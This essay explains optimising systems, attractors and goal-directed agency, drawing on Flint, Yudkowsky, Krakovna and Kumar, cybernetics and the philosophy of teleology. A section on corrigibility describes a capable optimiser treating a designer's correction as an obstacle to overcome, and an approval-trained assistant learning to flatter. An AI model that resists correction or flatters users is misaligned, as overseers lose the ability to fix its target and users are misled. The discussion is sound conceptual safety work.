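# How to design a system that reliably optimises towards a chosen target, and what makes a system a goal-directed agent

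## What attractors, goals and agents are

Some systems reach the same condition from many different starting points and return to it when disturbed. A healthy body keeps its blood sugar near one level after a meal or a fast, and the flyball governor on the steam engines of the 1780s kept a shaft near one speed as the load changed. People who build such systems want to choose the condition and be confident that the system will reach it. People who study them, including AI researchers, also want to know when it is right to say that a system pursues a goal rather than merely comes to rest. The terms for the first problem come from the mathematics of change and those for the second mostly from decision theory, so describing a system in the terms of one field does not settle a question in the other.

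A ball dropped into a bowl rolls about, loses energy to friction and stops at the bottom, wherever on the side it started. A thermostat set to 20°C switches a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer, so the room ends up near 20°C whether it began at 5°C or 17°C. Most people would say that the thermostat has a purpose and the ball has none, partly because somebody chose the 20°C. Another reason is that the thermostat is easier to redirect. A small turn of the dial sends the room to 23°C with the rest of the equipment unchanged, whereas making the ball settle two centimetres to the left requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) introduces the term "retargetability" for this ease of redirection. Having a dial suggests that the thermostat pursues a goal, but hardly proves it.

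### Where a system ends up

The state of a system is everything one needs to know about it now to work out what it does next. For the ball, that means position and velocity. Position alone isn't enough, because a ball lying still at the bottom and a ball rolling through it have different futures. A dynamical system is one whose state changes over time by a rule that depends on the state itself. The rule can be as simple as "halve the number". Starting from 100, the sequence runs 50, 25, 12.5 and so on towards 0, and starting from −3 also leads towards 0. Under the rule "double the number", 0 stays at 0, but every other starting number moves away from 0 without limit.

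In the halving system 0 is an attractor, a set of states that a system moves towards and then stays in. In the doubling system 0 is only a fixed point, like a marble balanced on an upturned bowl: it stays put if nothing touches it, and the slightest nudge sends it away for good. An attractor can also contain many states. Most thermostats leave a gap between the temperature that switches the heater on and the temperature that switches it off, so the room drifts up and down between, say, 19.5 and 20.5°C indefinitely, and the attractor is that whole loop. Mathematicians call such a loop a limit cycle. (Flint's essay gives a satellite in orbit as an example, which is a slip. A nudged satellite takes up a new orbit next to the old one and does not come back, as the essay itself points out elsewhere.)

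Mathematicians have never quite agreed on what else an attractor must do. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared the definitions then in use, found them too restrictive and proposed two conditions. A randomly chosen starting state must have some chance above zero of ending up at the set, and no smaller closed set may draw in essentially the same starting states. Neither condition requires the system to return promptly after a small push. In one of Milnor's examples, a point moves round a circle in one direction, with steps that shrink to nothing at one place. Every starting position leads to that place, but a point pushed slightly past it has to travel the entire circle to return. That place is an attractor under Milnor's definition, even though the system doesn't reliably correct small errors.

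Two more terms are easiest to see in a drawing. The state always moves downhill along the line, and the line's height only shows the direction of movement, not a physical quantity.

```
  \            R            /
   \          / \          /
    \        /   \        /
     \      /     \      /
      \____/       \____/
        A             B
```

A and B are attractors. A's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up at A, which here is every state to the left of the ridge R. The glossary entry *basin of attraction* on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, compares it to a drainage basin, in which all the surface water flows to the lowest point. A perturbation is a disturbance that changes the state while the system is running, shown in the drawing as a sideways jump. A jump that stays on A's side of the ridge only delays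 the arrival at A, but after a jump over the ridge the system ends up at B and doesn't return on its own.

The drawing cannot show a loop like the thermostat's, because a ball that only rolls downhill never returns to where it was. It also shows only changes to the system's state, but the system itself can change too. Flint's example is turning the ball into a cube, which no longer rolls to the bottom. A claim that a system is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which disturbances the system is robust to.

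Feedback occurs when two systems influence each other. The room's temperature determines what the heater does, and the heater changes the room's temperature. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it will leave the room cold on an unusually cold night. Feedback can also destabilise a system. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker forms a feedback loop that amplifies a faint hum into a howl.

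### The vocabulary of choice

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The thermostat's policy is almost exactly "heat if the reading is below 20°C, otherwise do nothing". In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) allows a policy to depend on the full history of observations and actions, and to involve chance. A poker player, unlike a thermostat, needs a policy that involves chance.

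A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an observer takes the system to prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. To use made-up numbers, the walker might give 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk with an umbrella and 0 to a soaking. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and taking it has 8, so the walker takes it. If the chance of rain is below 20 per cent, the walker leaves it at home.

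An agent can fit this description without anyone writing such numbers down. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem, which Levine restates, about preferences among gambles. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, they do not reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change their order. Then the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem concerns the pattern of preferences and does not imply that the agent contains a table of utilities.

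A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly affect which, as in fire → smoke → alarm. An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what changes. In Levine's example, seeing smoke is evidence of fire, but making smoke with a machine is not, because the machine cuts the arrow from fire to smoke. The intervening cause need not be a person, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* requires only that it come from outside in the right way.

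Intervening on a rule can reveal more than intervening on a value. Levine proposes connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. As the room cools, the thermostat signals for more heat, which brings in more cold air. The thermostat's policy hasn't changed, but the feedback that used to return the room to 20°C now drives it away.

In the loosest usage, an agent is a system with a policy whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, though people disagree about how much sense it has to make. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat low on the scale, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead higher, and a human being, who also chooses and revises goals, higher still. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had already defined purposeful behaviour loosely, as behaviour that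 may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and conceded that "may be interpreted" could look too vague to be useful.

### Convergence, pursuit and intention

We can now separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the system converges, whether it is pursuing something, and whether what it pursues is what its designers intended.

A tree cut off at the base sprouts a new trunk and grows back towards full size. Flint counts the tree as an optimising system, meaning one that moves from a broad basin of states to a much smaller set of target states despite perturbations, but not as a goal-directed agent. If Flint is right about trees, a system can converge on a target without pursuing it.

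A system can also pursue a goal that has no final state. Another of Flint's examples is a person working to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit and so need not settle at any value. A system can also pursue the right goal and end up in the wrong place. Levine imagines a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone leaves the pizza in traffic because its beliefs about the world are wrong, so the map is what needs fixing.

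Intention can fail even when every other part of the system works. Suppose a company wants its content recommender to benefit users, but never defines "benefit" and measures success by time spent on the platform. As Levine observes, material that leaves a user angry, misinformed or addicted can score well on that measure. An effective recommender will reliably increase time on the platform, and improving it will make the outcome worse. A thermostat mounted above a lamp has a simpler version of this problem. It reads 20°C while the rest of the room stays at 16°C, though few people would say the thermostat prefers 16°C.

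These questions need different evidence. One can test for convergence by starting the system in many states, pushing it, and watching where it goes. This doesn't establish pursuit, because the ball also arrives at the same place without pursuing anything. Even when a system is plainly pursuing something, its behaviour alone may not reveal what. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world. For example, a drone that leaves pizza on a highway could equally well have a sound goal and a bad map or a malicious goal and a good map. Judging intention requires comparing the system with what its designers intended, which no measurement of the system can reveal and which the designers themselves may not have worked out.

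### Why a designer would want to be able to correct the target

A corrigible system accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it and does not obstruct either. The word comes from a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2014). The term describes a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite default incentives to resist.

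Shutting down on request is only part of this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the original requirements also include not deceiving the operators, and preserving and repairing safety measures such as the shutdown button. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt likewise ask that the system tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off.

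Being able to correct a system is useful because its designer may be wrong about the target. Suppose a designer is 90 per cent sure of having specified the right target, and that a system has a utility of 1 if it pursues the right target and −20 if it is left to pursue the wrong one. Without the possibility of correction, building the system has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. If the designer can notice the error and stop the system, limiting the loss to 1, the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that somebody does notice the error. A designer with no doubt at all would gain nothing from being able to correct the system, but such certainty is rare. The specification may be wrong, as when an assistant trained to win users' approval learns to flatter them. Even if the specification is sound, the system may have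 learned something else from its training examples. People also change their minds about what they want after the system is in use.

Systems that converge well can also be harder to correct. Flint describes adding a robot to the ball's valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the ball, a capable enough robot lifts the ball over it. The designer would want this if the barrier were a fallen branch, but the robot does the same if the designer put the barrier there because the bottom of the valley turned out to be the wrong place. A correction can look just like a perturbation, so the better a system is at overcoming perturbations, the less its designer can count on correcting it by getting in its way. The thermostat doesn't have this problem because nothing in its policy acts on the dial. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020)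 makes a comparison with an employee who ignores criticism but whom the employer can still dismiss. That remedy works only as long as the employee cannot block the dismissal.

These distinctions determine the order of the work. A designer, or anyone examining a system that somebody else built, first identifies the target by finding out where the system goes and from how wide a basin. The next step is to test whether the system is an agent, because a ball and a robot that both reach the bottom of a valley call for different precautions. If it is an agent, one can measure how strongly its behaviour is directed at the goal. It makes sense to design for convergence on a chosen target only after these steps, because feedback can converge on the wrong state just as dependably as on the right one. The designer has to keep the target correctable from the start and have the means of correction working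 before testing the result, since the test may well show that the target was wrong.

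## Checking whether a system converges on a target

Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, with its broad basin, much smaller target and recovery from perturbations, comes close to being a test that anyone can run. To apply the definition in *The ground of optimization* to a particular system, one has to:

1. fix the states under consideration, including those of the machinery that does the work;
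2. name the target;
3. start the system in many states and record which of them lead to the target, since those make up the basin;
4. choose some perturbations and apply them while the system is running;
5. see whether it still reaches the target.

Most disputes about the definition turn out to be about two seemingly routine steps, fixing the states and naming the target. When a computer searches for a number, Flint counts the physical states of the whole computer, not just the values the number could take. Counting only those values would mean studying an inert object that is changed by something outside it.

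### A program that finds √2

Flint's first example is a few lines of Python, and a pocket calculator is enough to check it. The program holds an estimate x of the square root of two. It scores the estimate by (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is exactly 2, and repeatedly moves x a short way in the direction that lowers the score. The slope of the score is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so each round applies the rule

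```
new x  =  x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)
```

and the program stops once the slope is smaller than 0.00000001. Starting from 1, the estimate goes to 1.004, then to 1.008, and after about 1,300 rounds it has reached 1.41421356.

Suppose somebody opens a debugger in mid-run and overwrites the estimate with 10. The next values are 6.08 and 5.23, and the estimate works its way down to √2 from the other side. Flint is right that this is unusual. Most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable they depend on. (Flint adds that a run with time to converge fully gives the same answer to the last bit. The program as written stops about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ short, so approaches from above and below differ in the ninth decimal place.)

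Flint also writes that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever", which is too strong. Multiplying out the rule gives x(1.008 − 0.004x²), so whether the guesses converge depends on the factor in brackets, which multiplies the guess at each step.

| First guess | Next values | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.62, 1.616, … | √2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, … | 0 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008, … | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, … | −√2 |
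| 21 | −15.88, 0.003, … | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, … | nowhere |

The bracket is positive as long as x² is below 252, so a positive guess below about 15.87 stays positive and ends up at √2. A larger guess crosses zero on the first step and becomes negative. Between 15.87 and about 22.4, guesses end up at √2 or −√2 in alternating bands that get narrower. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, x² exceeds 502 and the bracket is below −1, so every step flips the sign of x and increases its size, and the numbers soon become too large for the computer to store. A guess of 0 doesn't move because the slope there is zero, and the program reports it as the answer because it stops when the slope is small.

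The width of the basin depends on the chosen target. If the target is √2 alone, the basin contains only half of the guesses between −22.4 and 22.4. If the target is either square root of two, the basin contains every guess in that range except 0 and some isolated numbers that land exactly on 0. The program behaves identically in both cases. A designer can also widen the basin by reducing the step size. With a step size of 0.0001, the program converges from guesses out to about 70.7, but it takes roughly ten times as many rounds.

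### Three measures

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimising systems. One is robustness, which is how many respects one can disturb the system in, and how far, without changing where it ends up. The square-root program is robust only to changes in its estimate, and only within the limits just worked out. Flint's self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another position on the road, but not if someone alters the memory that holds its code. Making a system more robust in one respect can make it less robust in another. The robot that lifts a ball over barriers helps the ball reach the bottom of the valley more reliably, but a single flipped bit in the robot's memory may be enough to stop the ball getting there, while hardly any change that small would have stopped a ball rolling on its own.

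Duality is the extent to which a system can be separated into an engine that optimises and an object that it optimises. In a room where a robot is moving a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. A tree has no such division. Flint argues that even its DNA is not a separate engine, because every cell carries a copy, damage to a few copies rarely matters, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell around it.

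A better way to find a system's engine than looking for the brittle component is to change the effects of a component's actions and see whether it adapts. Flint observes that in a system with high duality the engine tends to be brittle and the object is not, but a computing cluster that keeps running after losing a server is still the engine of whatever it does.

Retargetability, which the thermostat has and the ball in the bowl lacks, also requires that the system still optimise after the small change. Replacing the 2 that the square-root program subtracts with a 3 makes its estimate converge to √3, about 1.732. Similarly, flipping the sign of one calculation could make a robot carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Retargeting a tree to grow leaves of a different shape, however, would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

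Retargetability also has limits, which Flint doesn't discuss. The square-root program, with its step size of 0.001, settles only for numbers below 250. If one replaces the 2 with 300, the estimate jumps between about 12.7 and 19.7 forever instead of settling at √300, about 17.3. So a claim that a system is retargetable should specify the range of targets. This program is also easier to retarget because anybody can read it and see which number to change, which is not true of a trained neural network.

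### The procedure on harder cases

Flint tests the tree by imagining it in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target is every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree has grown as large as its biology allows. Branches can fork in many ways, so there are many such arrangements, but they are a tiny fraction of all the arrangements of the same atoms. The basin is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, even if it is only a seed in the ground. If someone moves soil or cuts off a branch, the tree still grows to full size, but in a different shape. The tree passes the test because the target is a set of arrangements. If the target were one exact shape, any pruning would make the tree fail.

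Whether a system converges depends on the target. Flint's billiard balls come to rest through friction, but in a different arrangement if someone moves one while they are still rolling. The table doesn't converge on a particular arrangement, but it does converge on "all balls at rest, in any arrangement". This set is a tiny part of all the combinations of position and speed, every start leads to it, and nudging a ball doesn't prevent it. Flint's conclusion that the table has no set of states to which it returns despite perturbations is therefore too strong. Similarly, Flint's satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, but if it flies low enough to encounter atmospheric drag, it will eventually become wreckage, as it would from almost any nearby orbit.

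The bottle cap example comes from the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A cap keeps far more water in a bottle than there would be without it, yet hardly anyone would call it an optimiser. In Flint's analysis, the basin and the target both consist of the states with the water inside the bottle, so the system does not move from a larger set of states to a smaller one. The cap still fails Flint's test if the basin also includes states with water outside the bottle, because stray water does not go back in. A cap that let water molecules in but never out would pass in a sealed room, because it would slowly gather all the water into the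 bottle.

Filan's other example is the liver. A person without a liver would earn nothing, so the definitions Filan attacks imply that the liver optimises its owner's bank balance. Flint's procedure applies to the whole system of person and economy, which does tend towards a higher balance despite obstacles. Flint does not answer whether the liver is the optimiser, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This reply is reasonable for bank balances but would be a poor general policy, because people who want to switch off or repair an optimising system need to know which part of it does the optimising, if there is such a part.

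Filan later found a case where the definitions fail in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a competent Go player is trying to win. Unknown to the player, a champion stands ready to take over if the player vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing the player would make a win more likely, so by the "compared with its absence" standard the player isn't optimising for a win. Filan thinks that Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. This makes sense, since the game still heads towards a win from many board positions and after many setbacks.

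Flint considers the universe at most an extremely weak optimising system, even though the second law of thermodynamics drives it towards maximum disorder. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are already at or near maximum disorder, so the target is nearly as large as the basin. The second law also causes a practical difficulty. A tree or a robot sealed in a chamber eventually runs out of power and decays, so strictly speaking nothing stays at its target for ever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or specifying a time limit, and a report of a convergence test should include one or the other.

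### Counting how unlikely the outcome was

An older proposal measures the outcome and ignores the route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and a way to measure how many there are. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, divide by the total, and take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

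```
bits  =  log2( all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one )
```

If only one state in 1,024 is at least as good as the result, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A result in the best millionth corresponds to about 20 bits.

The two approaches give different results when an outcome is due to luck. Someone who wants heads and gets ten heads from ten coin tosses has a 10-bit outcome. Flint's test finds no optimising system there, because nothing turns a coin back if someone turns it over. A ball that rolls to the lowest of 1,024 equally wide positions in a valley also gets 10 bits if we rank lower positions as better, but it passes Flint's test.

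The number measures how surprising the outcome would be without an optimiser. It is therefore evidence for an optimiser, but it can mislead, and Yudkowsky would not infer a mind from it alone in either case. A comment under the essay points out that if any optimiser worth considering would have achieved 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was no optimiser.

Yudkowsky requires that describing a system as optimising predict more than a plainer description does. We don't need to say that a coin "wants" to land heads if "it always lands heads" predicts its behaviour just as well. Optimisation becomes the better explanation when we can disturb a system in ways that make its intermediate steps hard to predict while a narrow final outcome stays predictable. This is close to Flint's idea of robustness, but Yudkowsky's criterion depends on what the observer knows. For example, a sufficiently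 powerful mind could predict a human being step by step, so it would not need to describe the human as optimising.

The number of bits also depends heavily on which outcomes one counts. If all numbers from 0 to 15.87 count as equally likely outcomes, the square-root program, which gets within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2, scores about 34 bits. If the range is 0 to 1,000 instead, the same accuracy scores six bits more, even though the program diverges from most of the added starting points. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, makes this choice explicit by including a default distribution, which describes the outcomes expected if nobody acted or if everyone took some standard action. The number of bits doesn't measure effort either, since picking the best of 1,024 random tries typically scores about 10 bits too.

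Yudkowsky's measure does work better than Flint's approach for something like a bank balance that keeps rising. Flint's approach needs a set of target states, and it is hard to say where that set begins. I would still put Yudkowsky's measure second for checking a design, since a designer mostly wants to know what happens after the next disturbance.

### A world small enough to be exact

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) tried to give fully precise definitions of two of Flint's measures, robustness and retargetability. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. The game suits this purpose because its rules don't distinguish an agent from its surroundings.

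Their definition uses a pattern of live cells p, a set of target board states P, and a set of contexts C. Each context fills in the rest of the board. The pattern is robust for P within C if, for every context in C, the board containing p eventually reaches P. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. A context can contain a moving pattern that will hit p fifty steps later, so the definition doesn't need to treat perturbations separately. Kumar and Krakovna acknowledge that some outside interference probably can't be represented as part of a context.

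Several of Flint's examples have a counterpart on the board. The ball in a valley corresponds to an "eater", a small stationary pattern that destroys gliders (five-cell patterns that travel diagonally) when they run into it, and then recovers its shape. If the context contains only gliders heading for the eater, the board ends up empty except for the eater. The satellite corresponds to the glider, which a collision can redirect and which doesn't then resume its old path. The bottle cap corresponds to the block, a two-by-two square that stays unchanged until something hits it.

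I find the block less clear-cut than that. If you delete one of its cells, the gap has exactly three live neighbours, so the missing cell comes back at the next step and completes the block. Whether the block recovers depends on the perturbation, as it does for any other system.

Krakovna and Kumar count a pattern as retargetable for a list of goals if, for each goal, some slight variant of the pattern is robust in the same set of contexts. A glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders, qualifies for four goals, because rotating it can send gliders into any chosen quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer qualifies for far more, because changing its input changes what it computes without changing its machinery.

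This led them to speculate that the two measures conflict. If a small change can redirect a system, a stray glider might make that change by accident, so the system would not be robust. I suspect this holds only where accidents can easily produce the change. A combination lock opens after a few small turns of the dial, but knocking it about hardly ever opens it. To build a dependable system that its operators can still redirect, designers need a way to redirect it with a small change that the operators know and that is unlikely to happen by chance.

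### Is the test too easy to pass?

The most basic objection is that nobody has specified how small the target must be. Krakovna and Kumar list possible measures of size, such as the number of live cells or the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern, but don't choose one. Without a fixed measure, it is easy to make a system look better without improving it. A program that only sets a variable to zero has a basin of 1,024 values if the variable holds 10 bits and about 18 billion billion if it holds 64, but the larger variable doesn't make the program better at anything. I don't think a threshold would help, but testers can fix the states before the test, report the sizes of the basin and target, and compare only systems tested on the same states.

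Flint's three wordings of the definition are also not quite equivalent. The opening summary requires a closed system with a broad basin and a small target. The introduction refers to "some part of the universe" moving predictably. The formal statement requires only that the basin be larger than the target. The universe meets the formal statement because its basin includes a few orderly states that are outside the target, but it fails or nearly fails the other two. The closed-system requirement also matters for a tree, which needs light, so the system must include a light source.

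A review under the essay adds that "despite perturbations" is redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the state inside the basin can't stop it from reaching the target. That is correct for the square-root program, which still reaches the target if its estimate is overwritten with 10, but not with −5. The phrase is still useful as a reminder to find out which disturbances leave the state inside the basin.

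One could say that every process optimises for whatever state it ends in. *Defining optimization*, a list of hard cases from the research group Dovetail, describes this problem as no serious threat, but one that a good definition should clear up. Naming the target in advance removes most of the problem. If the target is the exact resting place of every billiard ball after the break, one nudge is enough to make the balls stop elsewhere and refute the claim that the system optimises for it. Some targets are trivial even when named in advance. In the Game of Life, any pattern reaches the target "the board contains this pattern" at once, in every context, just by being there. Krakovna and Kumar ran into a version of this problem. They first counted the empty board as an optimising system, because a few scattered live cells die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew the claim when they noticed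 that every finite pattern recovers in the same way from scattered cells in its empty regions.

Flint's test can't be applied to some things that look like optimisation. A program can find the lowest point of a simple curve by solving an equation in one step, which leaves no series of improving estimates to disturb. Filan's more worrying objection is that part of the point of a definition is to avoid running systems that optimise, while Flint's test requires running the system and interfering with it. That is fine for a thermostat but could be reckless for a powerful system. Filan wants a criterion that one can check from the source code, but knows of none that works.

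The remaining objection is that simple attractors pass the test. A hot metal bar evens out its temperature from almost any starting pattern, even if one end is heated partway through, so it counts as an optimising system. Dovetail accepts this and says that the more interesting optimisers are agents. The review under Flint's essay distinguishes agents by their ability to learn, since an agent can steer towards its goal in a range of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Ignoring this difference, the review argues, puts pandemics and runaway warming in the same class of danger as AI. Flint replies that systems lie on a continuous scale, from the ball up to the ball with a robot, and that those further up withstand more kinds of disturbance. I think it is right to count the metal bar as an optimising system, provided that nobody takes passing the test to mean having a goal.

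## Telling the pursuit of a goal from mere settling

A hot metal bar evening out its temperature and a squirrel storing food for the winter both pass Flint's test, but hardly anyone would say that the bar is trying to do something. Philosophers discuss this difference under teleology, the explanation of a thing by its end or purpose. Elizabeth Anscombe held that "why?" has two kinds of answer. *Final models* (Compagno, 2023) illustrates them with a pot of water, which is boiling because the stove is on and also boiling in order to cook noodles. The first answer gives a cause and the second gives an end, and both can be true at once.

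Answers of the second kind are puzzling because nobody has cooked the noodles yet. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* notes that causes lie in the past and a goal lies in the future, so it seems mystical to suppose that a state that does not exist yet could influence the present. A cook is already thinking about noodles, and that thought can cause the cooking. But a thermostat has no thoughts, and it is unclear what thoughts, if any, a squirrel has. An account of goals therefore has to explain behaviour by something in the present or past that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl lacks.

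### Feedback and the missing nut

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained purpose in terms of feedback in a 1943 paper that grew out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that used tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper's example of a purposeful machine is a target-seeking torpedo. At every moment the torpedo steers by the gap between its present course and the target's position. That gap exists now, so no future event has to cause the torpedo's present behaviour. A clock has no purpose in this sense, even though somebody designed it for one, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

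A thermostat passes this test, and so does a squirrel following a scent. The ball is harder to rule out, because the slope pushes it back harder the further it rolls up the side, which looks just like error correction. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* excludes the ball by requiring purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. The ball only gives back the energy somebody put in by lifting it. But the paper's example of passive behaviour is a bird's soaring flight, so a vulture looking for carrion would have no purpose while it soared. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, use sailing as a model case of goal-directed behaviour because a boat can zigzag against the wind, even though the wind drives the boat just as rising air carries the vulture.

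The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the theory in the same journal in 1950. He argued that the definition is too loose, since almost anything ends up in some definite relation to something else, which an observer can then call its goal. He also argued that a goal need not exist. People feel in their pockets for matches that are not there, and alchemists spent their lives seeking the philosopher's stone. Suppose a squirrel digs where it buried a nut, but another squirrel has already taken it. The theory requires "signals from the goal" at some point, and a missing nut sends none, yet the digging is as purposeful as it would be if the nut were there.

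The obvious way to deal with the missing nut is to put the goal inside the system. A thermostat compares its reading with a setting, which exists whether or not the room ever gets warm. A squirrel might likewise carry some record of the nut, or of what finding one is like. But this gives up the 1943 paper's aim of defining purpose from an object's inputs and outputs, without looking at its internal organisation.

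### Nagel's pendulum problem

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to do without both the energy condition and the signals. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel calls behaviour plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from the goal. For example, a mammal's blood stays about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that change whenever the animal drinks or sweats.

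A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, and so is a pendulum that friction brings to rest. Nagel saw that without a further condition, the label "goal-directed" would fit "well nigh all processes" and be useless. He therefore required that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of another at the same moment. A simple pendulum fails this condition because the bob's displacement fixes the force that pulls it back.

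Bedau tries several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each:

- **At least two independent variables of any kind.** A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length varies with the temperature of the air, which nobody could work out from gravity alone.
- **At least two independent restoring forces.** A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath passes.
- **Restoring forces that are also coordinated.** The magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other.
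- **Restoring forces independent of the disturbing ones.** This rules out healthy animals, in which the two balance.

Nagel's final version requires the quantities involved to be independent except where the system itself balances them. If someone disconnects the governor from a steam engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms, so the balance came from how the parts were connected and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau answers that a marble resting in a bowl also meets this requirement, because the forces on the marble no longer balance if someone shatters the bowl.

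That reply overlooks a difference between the two cases. The unhitched governor still has arms that can spread, whereas the shattered bowl exerts no restoring force that could vary. But a ball tied to a post by a spring doesn't have this problem. Once the spring is unhooked, it can be stretched by any amount wherever the ball is, and nobody thinks that hooking it up again gives the ball a goal. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning value. We can accept that Nagel's condition doesn't exclude the pendulum for good without going that far.

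### Being there because of what it does

Larry Wright instead explained functions and goals by their causal history. *Functions* (1973) proposes that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is not. Wright treated behaviour in the same way: an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the action tends to bring the goal about and the animal does it because of that tendency.

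The ball fails this test. Its rolling does bring it to the bottom, but it rolls because of gravity and the slope, and it would roll the same way if someone had cut a hole halfway down. The thermostat passes by way of its designer, who wired it to switch the heater on at low temperatures because doing so warms the room. The squirrel passes through natural selection and perhaps learning, since digging of this kind has tended to turn up nuts, and that is why squirrels do it. The missing nut is no longer a problem because earlier nuts do the explaining. (The "because" also suggests an experiment, which is to change what an action brings about and see whether the action changes.)

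Wright's account explains failure well. Babcock and McShea (2022) point out that a lion that always caught its gazelle would have no need to try, so trying implies that it could fail. Nagel's criteria of plasticity and persistence have trouble with failure. As Bedau notes, they would count a faulty system that steadily maintains the wrong state as directed at that state, rather than as failing to reach the right one. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, report that most work on how biological norms make error possible still relies on evolutionary history, an approach they want to replace.

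There are two well-known objections to Wright's account. In Christopher Boorse's 1976 counterexample, gas escapes through a break in a laboratory hose and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, but letting out gas is not what it is for. The second objection is that a system can lack the relevant history. A perfect copy of a squirrel, thrown together by chance this morning, would dig like any other squirrel, but on Wright's account it would have no goals. This matters to anyone who has to examine a machine without knowing how its makers arrived at it.

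### Goals as good predictions

Daniel Dennett's answer does not depend on a thing's history. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or by assuming that it works as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. We can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicting that it will do whatever those beliefs and desires make reasonable. Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing has beliefs and desires in the only sense he thinks matters.

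The strategy can also be applied to furniture. Dennett remarks that a lectern could be treated as a rational being that wants to stay exactly where it is, but this predicts nothing that wasn't already obvious. For the ball, the strategy makes a wrong prediction. If the ball wanted to be as low as possible, it would climb out of a small dent on the way down, but it stays in the dent. Dennett considered a thermostat a minimal case and denied that there is any sharp line between it and richer systems. The strategy is useful for the squirrel, since a person who knows nothing about its nerve cells can still predict that it will come back to the same tree after a dog has chased it off.

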